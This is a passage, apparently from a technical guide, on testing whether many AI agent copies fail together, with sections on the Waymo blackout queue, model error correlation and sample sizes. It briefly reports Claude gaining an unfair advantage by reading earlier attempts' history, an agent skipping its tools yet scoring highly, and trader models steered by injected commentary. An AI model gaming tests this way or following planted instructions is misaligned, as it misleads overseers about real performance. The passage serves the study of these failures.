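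Grading mistakes can have a very large effect on scores. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the benchmark CORE-Bench. One grader rejected the answer 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991… According to Anthropic, the score rose to 95% after researchers fixed such problems and ran the model with less restrictive software.

Graders can also be too generous. Iannillo and colleagues describe a run in which the agent converted units from memory instead of using the tools. The language model grading the run gave it 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. A copy that invents a plausible order status during an outage might get a similar score, so the grader should check the answer against the records.

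Sometimes the software around the agent fails. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined a public collection of failed runs by teams of agents. In 26 of the 58 runs with hand-built teams, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. A tester should log such crashes separately from wrong answers. They may still matter to the operator, because one filter change could stop many copies at once if the deployed fleet uses the same provider and software.

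The program that injects the fault can itself cause failures. Iannillo and colleagues checked for this by running every task with the program in place but not changing anything, and found no detectable effect on the results.

Leftover state is a particular danger when blocks run one after another. Suppose the payment service is down in one block, and the agent copies in that block leave 30 orders marked "refund pending". If the next block uses the same database, its copies may refuse those refunds as duplicates, and the tester will blame the new fault. Anthropic warns that leftover files, cached data and exhausted resources can make separate trials fail together. Leftover state can also raise scores, as in some of Anthropic's internal tests, where Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the history of earlier attempts.

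The tester should restore the database, files and notes before every run, as *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* does by building a fresh directory each time. The tester can check whether conditions have stayed the same by running the fault-free block at the beginning, middle and end. If one copy in 50 fails in the first fault-free block and 12 fail in the last, something has carried over from earlier runs or the provider has changed the model, and the tester can't trust comparisons of the faults tested in between.

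## Running many copies together

In a block of shared-fault runs, the tester restores the database before every run, so each copy has the payment service and support staff to itself, whereas deployed copies share them. When an event makes every copy ask for help, retry a call or sell the same asset, each copy's response makes conditions worse for the others. Copies that would have coped alone can then fail together, and separate runs will not show this even if every run includes the event.

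### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

A Waymo car sometimes sends a human assistant a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) states that traffic signals began to fail around noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

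City records suggest that some trouble started earlier. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also filed on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments, describes a Waymo car blocking traffic at 2:20 p.m., when the first fire crew reached the burning substation. The city counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, stopped Waymo cars blocked public transit vehicles, in one case for 41 minutes.

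Waymo also had too few people answering its hotline for emergency services. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent most of that time on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo had received a warning six months earlier, on June 8, 2025, when dispatchers made five calls to the same line and the company dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

Reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo suspended service. Stopping new rides doesn't free cars that are already stuck, and The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo let passengers finish trips in progress.

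City supervisors questioned Waymo at a hearing on March 2, 2026. According to the county transportation authority, SFCTA, people had to retrieve Waymo cars manually at least 63 times. Stopped cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and hindered firefighters responding to two fires. Waymo apologized and cited the surge in requests for remote assistance. Its representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic, how many remote operators it has relative to its fleet, or when it would have more capacity.

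An outsider would need those facts to reconstruct the queue. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a rough idea of the staffing, with about 70 assistants on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. But assistants are certified for different kinds of requests, and Waymo hasn't published how many could answer questions about dark signals that evening.

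### Cars or stoppages?

The figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis in SFCTA's account is almost certainly a count of stops rather than cars. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo withheld its figures at a conference with the regulator on January 9, but the company released some of them three weeks later. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. At most 829 cars could therefore have stopped, and the average was 1.9 stops per car.

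Waymo hasn't said how many different cars stopped, so the share of the fleet that failed depends on the definition of failure. The 63 retrievals amount to at most 7.6% of the cars if failure means that somebody had to retrieve the car, but the share could be anything up to 100% if failure means stopping for two minutes. Waymo points out that some stops came from ordinary congestion and that some retrieved cars had parked out of the way.

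Scoring each crossing separately would have given a fairly good result. Even if all 1,593 stops happened at dark signals, the cars made at least 77% of the 7,000 crossings without such a stop. Two days after the blackout, Fortune (2025) quoted Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, who thought the cars' software had probably not failed and called the event an "operational management failure".

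### Working out the queue

On an ordinary day, a Waymo car that asks for help gets it quickly. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), the company says that assistants answer in "a matter of seconds" on average and that cars resolve most of their questions before an assistant replies. A tester who took one car to an intersection where the traffic lights were out would probably also see it get help quickly.

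Suppose a company has 1,000 cars, which together normally send 10 requests a minute, and staff who can answer 20 a minute. A blackout raises the rate to 50. The queue then grows by 30 requests a minute, so after ten minutes 300 are waiting. The newest one will wait 300/20, or 15 minutes. If the company tested one car in the same blackout, staff would answer it immediately, because one car sends a request only about every 20 minutes.

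The result depends on the size of the fleet:

| Cars in the blackout | Requests per minute | Waiting after ten minutes | Wait for the newest request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0 | None |
| 300 | 15 | About 0 | Usually none |
| 500 | 25 | 50 | 2.5 minutes |
| 1,000 | 50 | 300 | 15 minutes |
| 2,000 | 100 | 800 | 40 minutes |

Nothing goes wrong until the fleet passes 400 cars, so a company could get through several blackouts with 300 cars and conclude that its system works. Something like this may have happened at Waymo, which says it set up the confirmation requests during its early deployment and that they worked well in smaller outages. Waymo could have used those outages to measure how many requests each car sends in a blackout. It could then have multiplied that number by the number of cars and compared the result with its staff's capacity to estimate when the system would fail.

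The constant rate is a simplification. If a waiting car sends no new requests, the rate falls as the queue grows, so about 240 requests are waiting after ten minutes instead of 300, and the queue levels off at 600, with a half-hour wait. But a stopped car can block others, which then need help too. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in images of the blackout. He also speculated that a poor system for sorting requests could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone. For example, helping the last car in a line achieves nothing if the first car is still waiting.

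The queue also lasts longer than the event. If power returns after ten minutes and requests fall back to 10 a minute, staff need another 30 minutes to clear the 300 waiting requests.

A tester who can't run 1,000 cars can reduce the fleet and the staff in the same proportion. With 100 cars and staff who answer two requests a minute, the wait after ten minutes is again 15 minutes, although chance affects the result more. Testing 100 cars with the full staff would show no delay.

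Waymo has since added an alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and it can now mark a region as blacked out. Cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights, a Waymo director told the hearing (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). In the example, cutting each car's requests by 60% would reduce the rate to 20 a minute, which the existing staff could just about handle.

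### A market of language-model traders

Copies can also affect one another through a price. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100 rounds of trading in a single asset. The asset's true value started at $100, rose to $120 a third of the way through and fell to $90 after two-thirds. Some traders were language models, which saw the price, their own holdings and a noisy estimate of the true value. The others traded at random. After each round, the price rose if traders had bought more than they sold and fell if they had sold more.

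Each simulation used copies of one model, either Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Ross and colleagues varied the share of traders that were models from none to all and measured the tracking error, which is the average distance between the price and the true value. With good information, the error fell steadily as the models' share grew. When all the traders were models, it was between $1.33 and $2.10, depending on the model. Acting alike helped here because the copies all pushed the price in the right direction.

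Ross and colleagues then gave every model trader eight pieces of commentary per round, all claiming that the estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high. Suppose the true value has risen to $120 and the price is still $100. A trader who believes that the estimate is 25% too high puts the value at $96, so it sells when it should buy. The tracking error now rose with the models' share of traders, and when every trader was a model, it reached five to seven times the level in a market of random traders. With neutral commentary, all of the models' orders had pushed the price towards the true value, but now only 42% of Sonnet's, 54% of Haiku's and 68% of Gemini's did.

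The neutral commentary is a good control because it shows that extra text alone didn't cause the errors. But the false commentary also included an instruction to act on the lower value, so the experiment partly measures whether models follow instructions in the text they read. News stories are rarely so unanimous or direct.

Ross and colleagues place their study closest to the common-exposure channel in finance, which corresponds to a common shock. But their traders also interact somewhat, since every order moves the price that all traders see in the next round. The published results don't separate the two effects. A single model trader with the same false commentary might have sold just as often, but the experiment didn't test this, since its smallest group was 20% of the market. Adding one model trader to a market of random traders would give the missing comparison.

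The simulation can't show what happens as a fleet grows, because its price formula divides net orders by the number of traders, so 1,000 identical traders move the price no further than ten would. Ross and colleagues say the effect of population size still needs testing. They ran only three simulations for each condition with commentary. They also note that real markets have many related assets and traders who adapt their strategies.

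### Comparing copies alone and together

To measure interaction, a tester runs copies alone and together under the same event, at several fleet sizes. The effect of interaction at each size is the failure rate of copies run together minus the failure rate of copies run alone. The effect can be negative, for example when copies correct one another's mistakes.

Suppose the refund tool starts attaching an unfamiliar warning to every refund, and copies that are unsure about it ask staff for confirmation. A copy fails if the customer doesn't have the right refund within ten minutes. These results are invented:

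| Copies running together | Failures on an ordinary day | Failures with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (many separate runs) | 2% | 4% |
| 100 | 2% | 5% |
| 300 | 2% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 61% |

For a single copy, the warning adds 2 percentage points to the failure rate. With 1,000 copies, interaction adds another 57 points. On an ordinary day, interaction adds only 1 point, so testing the whole fleet without the warning would also have missed the problem, as would stopping at 100 copies. Testers should increase the number of copies to the size of the deployed fleet, and beyond it if the operator plans to expand.

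A run of 1,000 copies is one observation of the fleet, because the copies affect one another. Treating them as 1,000 independent results would be pseudoreplication. Near the point where staff fall behind, one run may end with 10% failures and the next with 60%, so the tester should repeat the whole run several times and report each result.

The test set-up can create a queue that wouldn't occur in deployment. If all 1,000 copies start in the same second, they may overload the staff even when the average rate is low, so it's better to take the starting times from the operator's logs. A test account may also have a lower limit on calls to the model than the deployed fleet does, and copies that reach it will fail for a reason unrelated to the event.

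Running 1,000 copies several times can be expensive. The tester can instead run 50 real copies and have a simple program send the requests that the other 950 would make. If real copies resend a request after waiting a minute, the program has to do so as well. Replaying recorded requests would miss these retries because a recording doesn't react to delays, and the test would underestimate the queue.

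### Separating overload, contagion and common shock

In *overload*, copies use up something they share, such as staff time. Unlike in contagion, no copy has to fail first. A failed copy that keeps retrying can cause both contagion and overload, since its extra calls take capacity from the others.

The tester can separate the causes by removing them one at a time. Suppose that, after seeing the warning, a copy sometimes writes in the shared notes that refunds are suspended, and other copies repeat this to customers. The tester runs 1,000 copies with the usual staff and with ample staff, and with shared notes and separate notes. The warning appears in all four runs:

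| | Shared notes | Separate notes |
|---|---|---|
| Usual staff | 61% fail | 52% fail |
| Ample staff | 12% fail | 4% fail |

With ample staff and separate notes, 4% of the copies fail, the same as when they run alone. Ordinary failures account for two of those four points, and the common shock accounts for the other two. Overload adds 48 points (52 minus 4) and contagion adds 8 (12 minus 4). One more point arises only when both are present. The operator should therefore reduce overload first, by adding staff or by telling the copies what the warning means so fewer ask.

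If 20% still failed with ample staff and separate notes, the copies would probably be affecting one another through something the tester hadn't thought of, such as a limit on database connections. A high failure rate in that run would be a reason to recheck the list of shared tools and services.

All three causes probably contributed in San Francisco. The dark signals were a common shock, the requests overloaded the assistants, and some stopped cars blocked others. The public figures can't show how many of the 1,593 stops came from each cause. Waymo's logs might, if they record what each car was waiting for.

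### What a simulation can't settle

A simulation includes only the shared resources that somebody put into it. If a tester had simulated Waymo's whole fleet in a blackout but assumed an assistant was always free, the cars would have passed.

Later trouble in San Francisco involved other resources. On July 4, 2026, when more than 100,000 people came for the fireworks, a line of stalled Waymo cars blocked a key road, and some ran out of battery in the traffic (Barmann, 2026, *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*). The cars were only one cause of the gridlock, and Uber, which blamed them most loudly, was a competitor. In November, Waymo paused its service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and blocked traffic (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Marking a region as blacked out wouldn't have helped in either case.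 A simulation built to test the December fix could have missed both problems unless it also included batteries, road space and flooding.

People are hard to simulate as well. Staff facing 300 requests may work faster, approve them without looking, or give up. Customers who wait too long may open a second conversation, which adds to the load. Other companies' agents may use the same payment service, and an operator can't include them in its test without knowing how they will react.

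Real events and drills can test some of these assumptions. If a simulation predicts five times the usual number of requests in a blackout, the operator can compare that prediction with its logs from the next small blackout. It can also send its staff 50 practice requests a minute for ten minutes and count how many they answer correctly. SFMTA asked regulators to require robotaxi companies to write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets and to test those plans with local agencies, in tabletop exercises and sometimes on the road. After the July gridlock, the mayor asked the state for proof that driverless fleets can handle large-scale incidents, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). A tabletop exercise can show whether staff know whom to call, but to measure the queue, requests must arrive as fast as they would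 in a real emergency.

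## Testing whether a mix of models fails less together

An operator can try to limit the damage from a common shock by running some copies on a different model, hoping that an event that causes one model to fail will leave the other working.

Suppose the refund company moves 500 of its 1,000 copies to a second model. Customers don't get a second opinion, because a single copy still handles each request. If both models fail equally often, the average failure rate stays the same, but the share of the fleet that fails may vary less from day to day. Write V₁ and V₂ for the between-state variances of the two models, and Cov for the covariance of their failure rates across states. The between-state variance of the mixed fleet is

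(V₁ + V₂ + 2 Cov) / 4

If the models have equal variances, mixing them halves the variance when their bad days are unrelated (Cov = 0) and leaves it unchanged when they have the same bad days (Cov = V₁).

Mixing models involves a trade-off even when their bad days are unrelated. Suppose each of two models has one day in 250 when 90% of its copies fail. If those days never coincide, a fleet split evenly between the models loses about 45% of its copies on two days instead of 90% on one. That is better if the damage grows faster than the number of failures, as it does when support staff can handle 20 requests a minute but not 50. It may be worse if every visible failure risks an official order to stop, as in Wuhan.

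### Programs written by different models

Engineers met this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system takes a majority vote of the programs' outputs. In Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, 27 programmers wrote the same missile-launch program, and their versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict.

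In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They ran 48 programs on the same million random inputs. On 429 inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

Voting still reduced failures on average, from 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a trio. But 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed, so the other 5,452 must have averaged about 416 failures each. That is more than the single-program average and nearly all of the 429 inputs on which programs failed together. A trio usually failed on either none of those inputs or almost all of them, depending on whether two of its members had the same fault. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, which every agent had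 received.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 contest-style problems. Voting among three programs from one model achieved 27% of the improvement that independent failures would have brought. When the three programs came from at least two models, voting achieved 44%. Varying the programming language or the prompt made less difference than varying the model.

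They also report that programs share failures more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size. This would matter for fleets, because a common shock is also an unusual condition. Their score for shared failure rose from 2.04 on ordinary tests to 3.39 on edge cases. But the score grows roughly with the square root of the number of tests even if the correlation stays the same, and each problem had about 21 edge-case tests and ten ordinary ones. The difference in the number of tests alone would raise the score to about 3.0, so the evidence for a stronger correlation is modest.

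### Two agents on the same mission

The most direct test on agents comes from Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*. They ran 18,000 missions in which one agent passed its work to another. The missions were retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit, and ordinary code scored the results. The first agent always ran Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. The second ran the same model, a smaller one from the same company (Ministral 8B), or Google's Gemma 3 12B, for 6,000 missions each:

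| Second agent | Both failed | Only one failed | Neither failed | Both failed, as a share of missions with any failure | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 2,177 | 241 | 3,582 | 90.0% | 784 |
| Ministral 8B | 2,289 | 823 | 2,888 | 73.6% | 131 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1,987 | 514 | 3,499 | 79.4% | 107 |

Two instances of Mistral Small failed together in 36.3% of all missions. Independent failures at the same rates would have coincided in 14.6%.

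The odds ratio is the number of missions both agents failed times the number neither failed, divided by the number only the first failed times the number only the second failed. It would be 1 if the agents failed independently. The percentage column can mislead when one agent fails more often than the other. Ministral failed 51% of its missions and its partner 39%, so Ministral often failed alone. This lowers its percentage to 73.6% and makes it look like a more independent partner than Gemma, but the difference between the two replacements' odds ratios could be due to chance.

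Replacing the second agent's model clearly weakened the association, but choosing the replacement from a different vendor had no consistent further effect. The test included only one replacement model from each vendor, so it can't establish whether vendors matter in general.

The raw joint failure rates are less encouraging for an operator. Both agents failed in 33.1% of missions with Gemma, only slightly less than the 36.3% with two instances of Mistral Small. With Ministral, the rate rose to 38.2% because the weaker model's extra failures outweighed its greater independence.

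The handoff makes all of these numbers harder to interpret. If the first agent passes on a wrong figure, the second may fail because of it, which is contagion and not a shared weakness. Another run suggests that the quality of the first agent's work matters a great deal. Mistral Small failed 5.9% of missions when it followed the much stronger Grok 4.5, compared with 37.2% when it followed another instance of itself.

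Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore also ran agents in parallel, each given the mission separately and unable to see the others' work. In a three-agent set-up, two instances of Mistral Small both failed in 82.5% of the missions where at least one did, with an odds ratio of about 142. Using a different model again weakened the association. Contagion can't explain these results, though it may have contributed to the higher figures in the handoff.

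Two of the three agents in the parallel runs always ran Mistral Small and served as a control. The association between them hardly changed when the third agent's model was replaced, so drift between runs is unlikely to have caused the differences. The replacement models differed from Mistral Small in ability as well as identity, and the experiment couldn't separate the effects of the two.

### Shared errors across many models

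Larger surveys show that it is hard to find models that make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong answers. Pairs from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often. So did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies, which is a problem for an operator who wants to combine the two best models.

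Models from different companies can also have a hidden connection. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no published link between the two models.

Models can fail together without giving the same wrong answer. If one copy refunds 54 cents on a $54 order and another refunds $5,400, both have failed. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, counted joint failures directly. On 330 maths problems, all 67 models failed the same 17, or 5.2%. Chen also fitted a dependence model to each model's failure rate and the correlation between every pair, which predicted that all 67 would fail only 2.3% of the problems, or about eight. With so few problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%, but that whole range is above the prediction. For some of the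 17, the answer key may be wrong or the grader may have been unable to read correct answers, and either would count as a failure for every model.

Pairwise correlations can't reveal how often three or more models fail at once. Suppose three models, A, B and C, meet four equally likely events, and compare two possible patterns of failure:

| Event | Models that fail, first pattern | Models that fail, second pattern |
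|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | None |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

In both patterns, each model fails under two of the four events and each pair fails together under one, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But all three models fail together under one event in the first pattern and under none in the second. An operator who plans to use three models therefore has to count the events under which all three fail.

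The test's format also affects how often models appear to fail together. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions in two formats. At least one model got each question right when the questions were multiple-choice, but all the models failed the same ten when the options were removed. When dozens of models choose among a few options, one will often guess correctly. A refund agent isn't given options to choose from, so multiple-choice tests may understate how often every available model would fail at its work.

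Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict shared failure from ordinary text. They collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They then measured how much space a compression program saved by compressing two models' answers together, since texts that share more patterns compress better together. To remove the effect of character frequencies, they repeated the measurement with the bytes shuffled.

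Pairs with less in common also shared fewer wrong answers on each of ten separate benchmarks, after allowing for the models' ability and the similarity of their answers' meaning. The association was weak, with an average rank correlation of −0.216 between how much a pair differed and how many wrong answers it shared, which corresponds to about 5% of the remaining variation between pairs. The method could help an operator shortlist second models, but the operator would still need to test how they fail.

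### The choice of baseline

All of these studies compare joint failure with a baseline for what would be normal, and Jo and colleagues argue that no baseline is neutral. Their results on question difficulty and on OpenAI's models show that the estimate depends on both the baseline and the set of models compared. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of joint failure.

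Jo and colleagues advise deciding on theoretical grounds what the baseline is allowed to explain, trying several reasonable baselines, and investigating if the results differ. When they investigated Hugging Face's leaderboard of mostly open models, which Kim and colleagues had also analysed, they found two clusters of models that matched developers and model families better than subject strengths. They conclude that some of the shared behaviour on that leaderboard is real.

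The dispute matters less for estimating losses, because the operator can count the failures. If a leap day makes every model refuse valid warranty claims, the shop has wrongly refused the same number of customers whether or not an analyst calls it a hard day. To decide whether a second model is worth adding, the operator needs a comparison, and a second group of copies running the current model is a natural one.

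A more serious limitation is that the studies use fixed problems and don't compare the models across shared events. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran their campaign in about four hours on one day. Such studies show how far the same tasks are hard for two models in one state s of the formula for p(x, s). The covariance in a mixed fleet depends on whether the models have the same b(s), their response to a change that affects everyone. Two models could do badly on the same maths problems but respond differently to a leap day, or make unrelated mistakes on a benchmark and then both miss the switch to cents.

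Tieman and Markou borrow the term *response diversity* from ecology, where it means variation in how components that do the same job react to a disturbance. A mixed fleet needs this kind of diversity, but their study involved no disturbance and no agents with tools.

### Comparing models event by event

To measure response diversity, the tester runs the candidate models side by side on shared-fault blocks, giving each model the same events, tasks, instructions and tools.

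In this invented test, the company runs model A now and is considering B or C. Each model has 50 copies per event, and the last two columns show a fleet split equally between two models:

| Event | A | B | C | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| "order_id" becomes "orderId" | 2% | 6% | 8% | 4% | 5% |
| Maker recalls a kettle | 8% | 10% | 84% | 9% | 46% |
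| Payment service stays down | 18% | 20% | 22% | 19% | 20% |
| Order records are a day out of date | 28% | 26% | 30% | 27% | 29% |
| Leap day | 90% | 86% | 6% | 88% | 48% |
| Amounts switch to cents, with the old tool description | 94% | 92% | 90% | 93% | 92% |

Each model fails 40% of the time on average over the six events, so an average score gives no reason to prefer B or C. If we call an event bad for a model when at least half of its copies fail, A and B have the same two bad events, the leap day and the switch to cents, while A and C share only the switch to cents. Adding B reduces the variance between events by about 6%, and adding C reduces it by about 47%.

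C may still be the wrong choice. The 47% counts all six events equally, but a leap day comes once in four years. If the shop has a recall every month, moving half the fleet to C would turn a small monthly problem into a large one. The operator should weight the events by frequency and ask whether fixing the date tool would be cheaper than maintaining a second model.

A second group of 50 copies of A shows how much the results in the table vary between identical groups. If the two groups of A differ by up to eight points on some events, a gap of that size between A and B means little. The comparison also needs models of similar ability, or at least a separate look at the averages. A stronger model can reduce joint failures just by failing less often, in which case the operator may do better to move the whole fleet to it.

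The last two columns are averages that assume copies don't affect one another. Before switching, the operator should run the mixed fleet together, because a flood of requests from C's copies could delay the answers A's copies need.

### When the models share a tool or an instruction file

The switch to cents defeats all three models because they read the same outdated tool description. He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, simulated this kind of problem with three reviewers who vote on risky actions, such as deleting a copy of a database. Two votes are enough for approval. In the simulation, a fault corrupts one source of evidence, and the reviewers either all rely on that source or each use a different one. These are the shares of unsafe actions that they approved:

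| | Same evidence | Separate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 97.3% | 6.7% |
| Three models | 96.8% | 6.7% |

He and Yu programmed the shared failure into the simulation and used no real language models. A simulated reviewer given corrupt evidence made the wrong decision about 90% of the time. If three reviewers each have a 90% chance of error, at least two will be wrong 97.2% of the time, so the result follows almost directly from the settings. The simulation can't show whether a different real model would have noticed the bad evidence. He and Yu have prepared 120 tasks to test this with real models but leave those runs for later.

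Their four combinations still make a good design for testing a real fleet. Suppose the refund company can use payment tools from two suppliers, and only one supplier switches to cents. Using the rates in the invented test, the failures would be:

| | All copies use the changed tool | Half use the other supplier's tool |
|---|---|---|
| Model A only | 94% | 48% |
| Models A and C | 92% | About 48% |

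For this event, the company should spend on a second tool rather than a second model. A second payment tool wouldn't help with the leap day, though, if both groups of copies still used the same date tool.

The tools must be separate, including the data sources behind them. He and Yu give the example of two reviewers whose different interfaces query the same database. Breaking only one interface would make the other reviewer look safe, so the tester should also corrupt the database. Similarly, two models that use the same search index will both miss a recall notice that isn't in it.

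An instruction file is harder to vary between groups of copies. If it says that customers have 14 days to return a product when the real limit is 30, a model that follows instructions more closely will refuse valid returns more consistently. The shared specification caused many of the joint failures that Ron and colleagues found, even though different agents and models wrote the programs. The company could have different people write the instructions for each group of copies, but then two customers with the same claim might get different answers on an ordinary day. It is easier to keep one file and release each new version in stages, starting with a few copies of both models.

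## How many events to test, and what the results support

The invented tests in earlier sections ran 50 copies on each of at most a dozen events. It is usually better to spend the same number of runs on more events, with fewer copies per event.

### Dividing the runs between events and copies

Suppose a tester draws m events at random from those the fleet will meet and runs n copies under each. (From here on, m counts events and no longer stands for the average failure rate.) The variance of the estimated average failure rate is

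between-state variance/m + within-state variance/(mn)

The within-state variance is the chance variation between copies that meet the same event. Extra copies shrink only the second term. The effective sample size is the number of independent runs that would give an equally precise estimate:

N/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here N = mn is the total number of runs and ρ is the intraclass correlation. Survey statisticians call the denominator the *design effect*. Fleet B, which loses 90% of its copies on one day in 250, has a ρ of 0.24. If each event is one of B's days, drawn at random, a tester can spend 1,000 runs in these ways:

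| Events | Copies per event | Worth in independent runs | Chance of including a bad day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 4 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 100 | 40 | 4% |
| 20 | 50 | 78 | 8% |
| 100 | 10 | About 320 | 33% |
| 500 | 2 | About 810 | 87% |

Estimating ρ requires more than one event, however many copies run under each. It also requires running at least two copies under the same event, to see whether they fail together.

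The effective sample size describes only the precision of the average. A tester who samples 100 random days will miss fleet B's bad day two times in three and estimate ρ at about zero. If the sample includes one bad day, the estimate is about 0.42. Neither estimate is close to fleet B's ρ of 0.24, so a report should include the number of bad events in the sample used to estimate ρ.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), a study of chemical warnings, had the same difficulty with repeated tasks. Three models read the official hazard statements for nine chemicals, ten times per chemical, which produced 267 usable runs. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues put the effective sample size anywhere between 9 and 267. Treating every run as independent gave estimates of the best model's failure probability of up to 3.6%, depending on prior assumptions, while counting each chemical once gave estimates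 of up to 33.5%.

These results also provide little evidence about correlation. Of the seven chemicals with several hazard statements, one model failed on one and another failed on three others. If the models failed independently, they would have no failures in common four times in seven.

Setting up an event also costs money, since someone has to build the fault and check the answer key. For a fixed budget, the most precise estimate of the average comes from

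n = √[(cost of setting up an event/cost of a run) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

If an event costs as much to set up as 50 runs and ρ is 0.24, the best number of copies per event, n, is about 13. A budget worth 6,300 runs covers 100 events with 13 copies each, which is equivalent to 335 independent runs. The same budget covers 63 events with 50 copies each, equivalent to 247 independent runs, or 121 events with two copies each, equivalent to 195. The tester won't know ρ in advance but can start with a rough estimate from a small pilot.

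A few copies are often enough to spot a very bad event. If an event makes 90% of copies fail, a test of ten copies will show fewer than five failures only about once in 7,000 tries. If the event makes 60% fail, the test will show fewer than five failures one time in six. A sensible compromise is to run ten copies under every event, then 50 more wherever two or more fail. With an ordinary failure rate of 1%, only about one harmless event in 230 would trigger the extra runs by chance.

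### What a clean result allows

Suppose a tester runs 30 events and sees no mass failure, having defined one beforehand as at least half the copies failing. If a share p of all events caused mass failures, 30 random events would all be clean with probability (1 − p)^30. This falls to 5% when p is 9.5%, so 9.5% is the 95% upper limit. For larger numbers of events, the limit is roughly 3/m:

| Events, all clean | 95% upper limit |
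|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the events are days, a limit of 9.5% still allows about 35 mass failures a year. Fleet B would pass a 30-day test 89% of the time.

Once there are enough copies to recognise a mass failure, adding more doesn't lower the limit. Repeats of the same event don't count as new events, so eight wordings of one recall notice are much closer to one event than to eight.

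Published limits also follow different conventions. Chen found no question that every model got wrong among 130 multiple-choice science questions, and gives an upper limit of 3%. The method in the table would give 2.3%, because it allows for the full 5% error at the upper end, while Chen's interval allows for 2.5% at each end.

All these limits hold only if the tested events are a random sample of those the fleet will meet in deployment. A hand-made list isn't a random sample, because people list events they have thought of and can simulate. Thirty clean results from such a list are good evidence about those 30 events, but they don't put a 9.5% upper limit on the share of future events that cause mass failures. If the list covers only 60% of the events the fleet will meet, the other 40% could all cause mass failures, and further testing of the listed events wouldn't rule that out.

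An operator can get closer to a random sample by drawing days from its own logs and rebuilding each day with its original date, tool versions, outages and news. The limit then applies to the mix of days in the log. But 3,000 days is more than eight years, and few operators of AI agents have logs that long.

A short log also leaves the frequency of each kind of event uncertain. Tunctürk and colleagues estimate it as a range. If a kind of event occurs on c of M logged days, its estimated share lies between c/(M + s) and (c + s)/(M + s), where s is a small number chosen in advance. With s = 2, tool releases on 12 of 200 days give a range of 5.9% to 6.9%. A kind of event that never occurred in those 200 days gets 0% to 1%, which reflects the uncertainty better than an estimate of zero. The operator can calculate the fleet's risk at both ends of the range.

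### Shock models and beta factors

Engineers have long modelled how redundant parts fail together. *A Multivariate Exponential Distribution* (Marshall and Olkin, 1966; journal version 1967) describes two components exposed to three independent streams of fatal shocks. One stream hits only the first component, at rate λ₁, another hits only the second, at rate λ₂, and the third hits both, at rate λ₁₂.

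The first component survives past time s and the second past time t if three things hold: no shock of the first kind arrives before s, none of the second kind arrives before t, and no shared shock arrives before the later of the two times. The probability is

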